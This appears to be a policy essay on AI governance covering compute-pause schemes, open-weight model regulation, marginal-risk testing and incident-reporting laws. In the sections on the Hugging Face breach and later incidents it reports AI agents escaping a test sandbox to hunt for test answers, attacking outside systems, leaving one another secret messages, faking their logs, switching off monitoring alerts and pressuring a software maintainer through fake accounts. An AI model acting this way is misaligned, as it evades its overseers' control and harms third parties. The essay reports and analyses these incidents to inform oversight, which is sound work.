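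These rules are hard to apply to open-weight models, which need no deployer and which users can retrain to weaken the safeguards. Buterin replied that the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway. He also defended the difference in treatment as a "tax" on control, meaning that developers who keep control of what they build should have to use some of it for the public's purposes, while those who give it up should have fewer obligations. But this principle would put less pressure on open-weight developers to take care before release, even though they have good reason to take more, since they cannot withdraw a dangerous model.

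Buterin's most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable too. If an AI system hacked a company's servers and used them to do catastrophic harm, the company would be partly liable for leaving them insecure. This would give owners a reason to protect their computers and biological laboratories. The rule would be hardest on owners least able to protect themselves, such as small hospitals and towns, unless somebody warned them what new models could do. Government testers could warn them, though Buterin does not ask for this.

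Liability is also limited by what a company owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs the company nothing extra. Buterin admits that liability does not cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support giving governments the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He calls this a soft pause, and believes a year of emergency effort could be worth a century of complacent work.

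One way to prepare is to make owners register their AI chips and to verify where the chips are. Buterin prefers a more technical method:

1. Manufacturers build a secure component into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
2. Once a week the hardware needs fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. If any of the three signatures is missing, the hardware stops.
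4. The same signatures work for every machine, so nobody can keep one running without keeping them all running.
5. Inspectors check sites at random.

He does not aim for a cut of 100 per cent because consumer computers would keep working. He thinks having to go online every week would be annoying enough to stop governments extending the scheme to laptops. The shared signature is meant to prevent favouritism. Ordinary safety laws tend to exempt the military and its contractors, but there would be no practical way to exempt them from this system.

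The soft pause would restrict computing power rather than the release of models. Developers would not submit models for approval, and a company with a finished model could still release it during the pause. The restriction is unusually broad, however, because every industrial AI chip would need a permit that expires after seven days, and any one of the three bodies could stop them all by refusing to sign. The halt treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave present AI applications in use, but Buterin's switch would stop a hospital's diagnostic system along with a dangerous training run. It would also take computing power from the people building defences, who by his own account need AI to work quickly.

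The scheme would not make existing models less capable either. An open-weight model that needs only a few chips might still run on hardware outside the scheme, though far fewer copies could run at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also recommends focusing on industrial-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, but adds that small-scale uses such as specialised military AI may need other controls. That gap is serious for Buterin because he fears militaries so much. A state with its own chip factories might also make chips without the secure component and hide them from inspectors.

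Buterin's scheme requires someone to decide when to stop signing. He would act on "warning signs" that an AI close to superintelligence had begun to do things that risked catastrophic damage, but he does not say who would look for those signs or how strong they would have to be. The three bodies could learn of them from laboratories' internal tests, incident reports or government testers. Without such sources, they would have to trust the companies or wait for visible harm. A register of chips would show where the computing power was, but not what anyone was doing with it. So the scheme needs much more official knowledge of AI than he asks governments to acquire.

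He regards both proposals as temporary, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. They are meant to give people time to secure computers, prepare for pandemics and learn to resist manipulation.

### Has Buterin changed his mind?

In November 2026 Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centres, as Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check*. That goes further than his position in January 2025, which was to limit computing power only if liability failed. But a person can support a slower build-out without wanting three international bodies to be able to shut off computing power.

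Later that month he published *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander opposes this strategy but still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander wants to preserve a fallback called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together when AI is close to becoming dangerous, and use their lead to make their AI safe.

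Buterin argues that Plan C amounts in practice to the nationalist case for winning the race, because both assume that the right people must get there first. He made the same objection in 2025 to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He wrote then that if limits are necessary, they should bind everyone equally, and he still holds that view.

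Buterin now says more about who should hold the models themselves. He sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, but he has also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights physically between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the complete set, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Nobody can both publish a model's weights and split them up in this way, so the two ideas fit together better as answers to different forecasts. Buterin says he has only "medium confidence" about where AI is going, and in the last part of his essay he asks what he would do if he expected superintelligence more strongly and were more opposed to open weights.

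EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes Buterin's alternative to Plan C as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. The list does not include a national testing office, although cross-border overseers would need people who could tell whether a model was dangerous.

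## What do open-source advocates accept, and what do they oppose?

Buterin's support for open-weight models depends on his forecast of where AI is going. The American companies that defended such models in July 2026 had a more immediate concern, a possible ban on Chinese open models. The Chinese company Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, K3 rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering the ban.

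On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, as James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such models, signed over the following weekend. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, by Willison's count in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

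### What the letter asks for

The signatories want policymakers to:

1. give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
2. invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
3. avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
4. treat *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts.

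The letter's signatories do not ask the government to test models, hire technical experts, collect incident reports or measure how people use AI. The evaluation frameworks come closest to such a request, but the signatories list them among shared resources for model builders. They ask for public money and freedom from restrictions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want the government to be better informed.

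The signatories leave room for some rules. The word "premature" implies that a restriction could be justified later, and they favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which somebody has to find and document. They expect a broad community of researchers and developers to examine open models. Outsiders can test any model they download, but they cannot see what criminals do with their own copies. Victims, police forces and security agencies hold most of the evidence of such misuse, so the signatories' standard for regulation depends on an official effort to collect it, which they do not request.

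### How the signatories differ

Some signatories already accept government testing. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have voluntary agreements with CAISI.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote the manifesto that Buterin answered, has published a much fuller agenda than the letter. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), the firm opposes licensing, bans, and rules that would have the effect of a ban. An example of such a rule is a law that makes developers withdraw a user's copyright licence, which open-source developers cannot do because their licences are irrevocable.

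Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz would punish the people who use AI to cause harm. They accept that some people will inevitably misuse open tools, but say open-source developers should not be liable for it. Under their rule, the victims of an attacker with no money would often have nobody to sue. Buterin would also hold users responsible first, but he would allow claims against developers too.

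The firm accepts some transparency rules. It wants the duty to disclose to fall on whoever has the information, usually the company that did the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A small developer who adapts somebody else's model often doesn't know what went into it. This limit is sensible, and a government that adopted it could still learn a good deal about the most capable models.

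Andreessen Horowitz also proposes a National AI Competitiveness Institute inside NIST, CAISI's parent agency. It would offer researchers and start-ups affordable computing power, data and evaluation tools. That would make outside testing cheaper, but the agenda does not include model testing by officials or incident reporting by developers.

One of the firm's arguments against California's SB 1047 is that developers of open models cannot control what others do with them. Ramaswamy and Perault quote Ben Brooks, then at Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison works against requiring developers to trace outputs, but is much weaker against requiring them to test their models, because a trained model has abilities that can be examined before release and blank paper does not.

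After the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, the company accepts that people can misuse open models but says the risks are not unique to them and must be managed wherever advanced AI is used. That principle is compatible with testing both open and closed models, though Nvidia asks for support rather than tests.

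The first 25 signatories included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects; and Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main place to download open models. Their signatures, like Meta's, commit them to the letter's requests but not to any view on licensing, incident reporting or CAISI, because the letter mentions none of these.

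Most of the companies would gain commercially from what they ask for. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and two of its biggest customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less. Forlini points out that users of open models could replace them as customers. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, told her it would welcome the price pressure from Chinese models. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, which need cheap models and can least afford lawyers. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since cheap open models could reduce its profit margins as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

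Axios suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. This fits Nvidia and Anthropic but not OpenAI and Google, which signed even though they offer mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. A few weeks earlier, the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market.

### What does a new model add?

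Advocates of open models often respond to warnings about misuse by asking how much risk a model adds beyond what existing tools pose. This is the *marginal-risk* test. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk, because library books already give the same instructions.

This way of thinking shaped federal policy in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reviewed open weights for the Biden administration. Ramaswamy and Perault write that the agency asked whether openness created risks beyond those of proprietary models. It concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them. This recommendation to measure without blocking releases is much closer to the idea of a better-informed state than the July letter is.

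For example, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were due for release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser and tracks how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). But K3 beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, The Decoder reported. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

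Suppose officials want to know whether publishing K3's weights would help criminals break into companies:

1. They compare K3 with the best closed models. It trails them by 44 percentage points, so it adds nothing to the most that AI can do.
2. They ask whether criminals can really use those closed models. Providers can refuse requests and shut accounts, so often the fairer comparison is with other open models. K3 is better than those, so it adds something.
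3. They allow for existing defences. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and an attack on a known flaw will normally fail against an up-to-date browser.
4. They estimate how many more break-ins would follow. No benchmark score can tell them this, so they need evidence about real attackers.

The increase is somewhere between none and modest, depending mostly on the comparison used in the first two steps. A developer that wants to publish its model will prefer to compare it with the best closed models.

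In October Moonshot applied a version of the test to its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used later in training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

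| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

With the removals, K3.1 Pro scored almost five points below DeepSeek's model. It would otherwise have scored almost five points above it and given attackers a better free tool than any other open model in the table.

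The same figures show a weakness in the test. K3 led the open models in the government assessment in July with about a third of the marks, and by late October two open models could solve more than 80 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's evaluation. If a regulator approves every release that adds less than some amount d, n releases can add nearly n × d without breaking the rule. The test also favours whoever publishes second. K3.1 Pro's score looks harmless beside DeepSeek's, but it would have been a large jump if DeepSeek had not already published. Officials could correct for this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year, and by tracking how much defences have improved since then.

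### Nobody can recall the weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

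Amodei objects to releasing the weights of dangerous models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. He therefore wants compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The industry proposals he praises would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The post does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly, but the proposal is at least a temporary gate because developers would have to wait for the test. The July letter does not support Amodei's claim that the proposal is close to a consensus, since its signatories warn against premature restrictions and do not ask for compulsory tests.

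The value of a delay depends on how soon somebody else will release a similar model. Holding back K3.1 Pro in October would have done little to keep its level of hacking ability from criminals, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher. Defenders would have gained more time if the first open model to reach that level had been held back, but perhaps only the few months until a second one appeared.

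A few months is enough to repair many software flaws but far too short to build defences against some biological threats. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. If that is right, the objection is much stronger for biology than for hacking, and a single rule for all open models would be too strict for hacking or too lax for biology.

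Amodei accepts that compulsory testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons. Baptista reports that in October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. The draft rules suggest that the Chinese government sees some of the same danger, although export controls are not safety tests. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the US government had not banned Chinese open models by mid-October and was relying partly on restrictions on government purchases.

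Moonshot's release schedule suggests a weaker alternative that needs no veto. The company launched K3 eleven days before its planned date for publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes published results by 24 July, three days before that date. For K3.1 Pro, it again offered the model through its own service first and planned to publish the weights within twelve days. During such a gap, anyone can test the model, and the developer can still fix it or withhold the weights. But the developer chooses the length of the gap, and testers using a hosted service cannot see how the model behaves after retraining.

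### Can developers remove the danger first?

The inability to recall a released model matters less if the developer can remove its dangerous abilities beforehand. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, and the result was discouraging. On the hacking test, the version trained without removals scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3. The removals lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain.

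This is probably because Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, so a model that programs very well will probably hack fairly well even if it was never trained on attacks. Removing data may work better in fields where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap less. Skilled users can also train an open model on the missing material, which is a reason to test how easily they could restore what the developer removed.

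Outsiders can test the K3.1 Pro that people download, but only Moonshot can compare it with the version it kept. To learn whether such removals work, a government would need access to both versions, through either an agreement with the developer or a legal power to ask for them. Open weights are not enough to answer this question, although the July signatories say that openness lets the public check a model's safety.

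### Who gains more from open models?

The letter's main response to safety concerns is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models that July, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders, and thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more.

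In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. The attackers used software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step, much of it designed for security teams to test their own systems. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which programs send requests to a hosted model, so the resellers were supplying illicit access to models that others run.

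This supports Amodei's view of who gains first. The agency's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, had also warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The attack software was originally a defensive tool that criminals took over.

The report's findings on the remedy give more support to the open-source advocates and to Narayanan and Kapoor. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. A hospital that removes forgotten passwords and installs updates is safer whatever model the attacker uses, and it would still have to do both under any licensing rule.

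The report also shows a gap in the marginal-risk test as people usually apply it. According to the NCSC, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, so a test that looks only at the hardest thing a model can do would find almost no added risk. Yet attacks rose, because AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, had described a similar pattern with an earlier Kimi model, which did well on structured hacking tasks but was worse than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials measuring marginal risk should therefore record the cost and number of attacks as well as the best benchmark score.

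K3.1 Pro cannot have caused the rise, which began in September, because Moonshot did not launch the model until late October. The NCSC's account also does not show how much of the rise came from open models, because the agency mentions them together with resold access to hosted ones. The distinction matters for policy because a provider can cut off a reseller it discovers, but nobody can withdraw a model that has been downloaded. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used, and the victims, who are usually the first to report an attack, will seldom know.

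## How does incident reporting work, and what does it miss?

Victims of an attack seldom know which AI model was involved, but if the model ran on a company's servers, the company may be able to identify it from its logs. Laws on AI incident reporting therefore place the duty to report on developers, mostly the few that train the largest models.

California's SB 53 has required developers to report incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national duty to report, along with audits and emergency orders. The European Union's AI Act already requires reporting, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power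 to enforce that requirement on 2 August 2026, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What counts as an incident?

Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
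2. a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. These thresholds leave out events that most officials would want to know about. For example, if someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was hurt.

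The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that an Illinois law does too. They point out that a government would learn little from a report of mass deaths, and they think the reporting threshold is far too high for such a light duty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report any theft of weights or loss of control, even if it causes no injury. However, the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer would have to decide whether the term covers a test agent that briefly reached a website it was supposed to avoid.

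The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before developers have to report it, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes.

### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

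The three American texts cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. The texts differ mainly in how soon developers must report an incident and who receives the report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
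| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Yearly summary, without names | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2028 |

The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with a fuller report later. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar arrangement. A quick notice can warn other possible victims, and engineers can explain the causes once they have stopped the damage.

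A Californian incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. From that, officials could not tell whether an escaped model had overcome strong defences or faced none. Arnold and Llerena would also ask what instructions the model had, how long the developer took to notice, and whether earlier incidents had given warning. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary add such questions by regulation.

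All three texts keep the reports largely secret. California and New York exempt them from public records laws, and the yearly summaries must leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the state pass reports to other government bodies, and California can share its reports with the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to any state attorney general who asked for them.

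Companies are more willing to report incidents when their reports are kept secret. Federal law keeps the aviation accident board's reports out of civil suits, but the reporting clauses in the three AI texts don't do the same for developers' reports. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep a report brief and to read the definition of an incident narrowly.

Victims and employees can sometimes supply missing reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a confidential California portal where the public can also submit reports. SB 53 gives certain employees of AI companies a separate channel.

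### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. AI agents running on those models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

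Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

The breach did not lead to a report under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had been injured, so only the category for deceptive models could have applied. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. They thought the hardest condition to meet was the materially higher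 catastrophic risk. In July, outsiders also did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

By late August, METR and Redwood Research, two outside non-profit research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, had found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. But the finding came more than 15 days after OpenAI acknowledged the breach, and after Snow told legislators that the law did not apply.

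This supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that the law makes a developer establish the most important facts before it has to report anything. A developer that investigates less may never learn enough to owe a report that a more careful developer might have to file. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report once OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, because agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company are a fairly clear case of lost control.

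Even the outside investigation had limits that a public authority might not have accepted. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the company responded.

In Europe, OpenAI did file a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the AI Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Part of the difficulty is that the Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market. A legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development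 or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. If it had involved only the unreleased model, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker.

### Other incidents during testing

RubyGems is a public service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about a security incident there and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI had reported another incident, whose legal status was in dispute. A clearer reporting threshold would help both companies and officials.

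*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) says that the AI companies' experiments also led to attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and says that OpenAI and third parties identified this and similar attacks after July. SB 53 would have required a report of the Australian case only if someone was injured or the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk.

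Reuters uncovered another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute had an incident of its own while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It and Anthropic both published analyses in October.

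That test doesn't fit the American definitions well. The fourth category in SB 53 covers deception aimed at the developer, but Mythos 5 deceived a stranger. The developer also has the duty to report, while the people who could best describe this incident worked for a government. A reporting scheme that leaves out government testers would miss tests like this one.

### Regulators ask for more

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and about an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents that the two companies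 volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts still disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act applied.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

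The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that no reporting law had produced.

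An official who could demand answers therefore uncovered more than self-reporting by companies did. The FRONTIER Act would allow both approaches. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers but would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so a suit like Bonta's could probably still go ahead.

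The suit may also make other companies less candid. Hugging Face had detected the breach, but OpenAI itself said that its models were responsible. A competitor that stays silent about a similar incident may avoid both publicity and subpoenas. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes the most cooperative companies to the most scrutiny. Giving every large developer the same reporting duty would reduce that disadvantage, which may help explain why OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

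### What a database of news stories leaves out

Where companies do not have to report incidents, researchers rely heavily on news-based collections such as the AI Incident Database, which are biased toward the kinds of incidents the press covers. If N incidents of some kind happen and each has a probability p of reaching the press, the database will contain about N × p of them. A reader who sees only that count cannot work out N without knowing p.

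Suppose a faulty model wrongly stops 1,000 people's welfare payments, and newspapers report 1 per cent of the cases. In the same year, 20 companies' chatbots insult customers, and newspapers report half of those cases. A database based on news reports will show ten cases of each, although the first problem is 50 times as common.

Whether a harm gets news coverage depends on things that have little to do with how serious it is. Somebody has to notice the harm and realise that AI played a part. Coverage is more likely if the story is strange, happened on a particular day and involves a famous company. If a model unfairly rejects someone's loan application, that person may never learn that a model was involved, so the case has almost no chance of being covered.

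News coverage also distorts trends. After the Hugging Face breach, journalists had a reason to look for similar stories, and Reuters found one from May. A chart based on publication dates would show a surge in incidents after July, even though some happened earlier. Sorting by incident date would correct the timing, but incidents from years when nobody was looking would still be missing.

In 2026, incident totals varied widely by source. The press had described a modest number of cases in detail, while OpenAI admitted to more than 80. MacCarthy and Beier cite an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. These figures surely count different things, since an experiment can go wrong without anyone losing control of a model. Without a shared definition, nobody can use them to tell whether testing is becoming safer.

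Under a reporting law, officials count the incidents that meet a legal definition instead of those that journalists choose to cover, but the definition can be just as selective. The official total for the summer of 2026 could be zero under SB 53's definition. But officials can publish the definition and change it, and companies must report incidents that meet it whether or not they make an interesting story.

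### Harm before release

The incidents of 2026 fit poorly with diffusion plans, especially Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on harm at the point of use. California and New York wrote similar thinking into their laws, which both describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment" effects. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test at the company that built them, not while working for a customer.

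Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that a laboratory running hundreds of agents on its own network is using AI, so the harm arose from use, and the developer was the first user. The breach also gives some support to resilience, because Hugging Face itself found and stopped the attack. But Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, and a small town's water utility might not have noticed such an attack.

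The breach is stronger evidence against their forecast that society will have time to adapt, because an outside company had to defend itself against a model more capable than any the public could buy, before independent researchers had been able to study it. Neither surveys of AI use nor tests of the models already on sale would have given any warning.

A release gate would not have prevented the breach either. OpenAI had not asked anyone for permission to release the more capable model, so a regulator would have had nothing to refuse. A gate could also increase the danger by making developers run more tests with the safeguards off. The nearest equivalent in drug law to a control on such tests is the separate permission for trials on people.

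MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. They think better isolation might have contained OpenAI's agents, but that no test environment is certain to contain a sufficiently capable model. Their proposal would control experiments instead of releases. This would involve regulators in a company's daily work much more than blocking releases does, and they would need to understand the experiments well enough to tell dangerous ones from routine ones.

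Governments could get more information without going that far. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require large developers to submit summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Narayanan and Kapoor could support a stronger version, since they accept compulsory transparency and the requirement would not stop anyone from releasing a model. Arnold and Llerena favour regular reports on models that the public cannot use, with minimum standards for the underlying assessments. Without such standards, a company that assesses its models less carefully has less to report.

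Every version relies on the developer to notice what its models are doing. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and in the FRONTIER Act start only when a developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred. Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A developer in that position could report everything it knew on time and still leave out the most serious incidents.

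## What does monitoring AI adoption tell a government?

Statisticians measure AI adoption by surveying the firms, workers and households that use AI, so they don't rely on developers to notice what their models are doing. If AI's effects come through adoption, as advocates of diffusion plans expect, the surveys give governments an early warning that test scores cannot provide.

To understand AI adoption, a government needs to measure more than the number of users. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also want to know how intensively people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and how much damage a mistake would do. They cite a popular comparison with the personal computer, in which about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20 per cent.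 But trying a chatbot costs much less than buying a PC did, so AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

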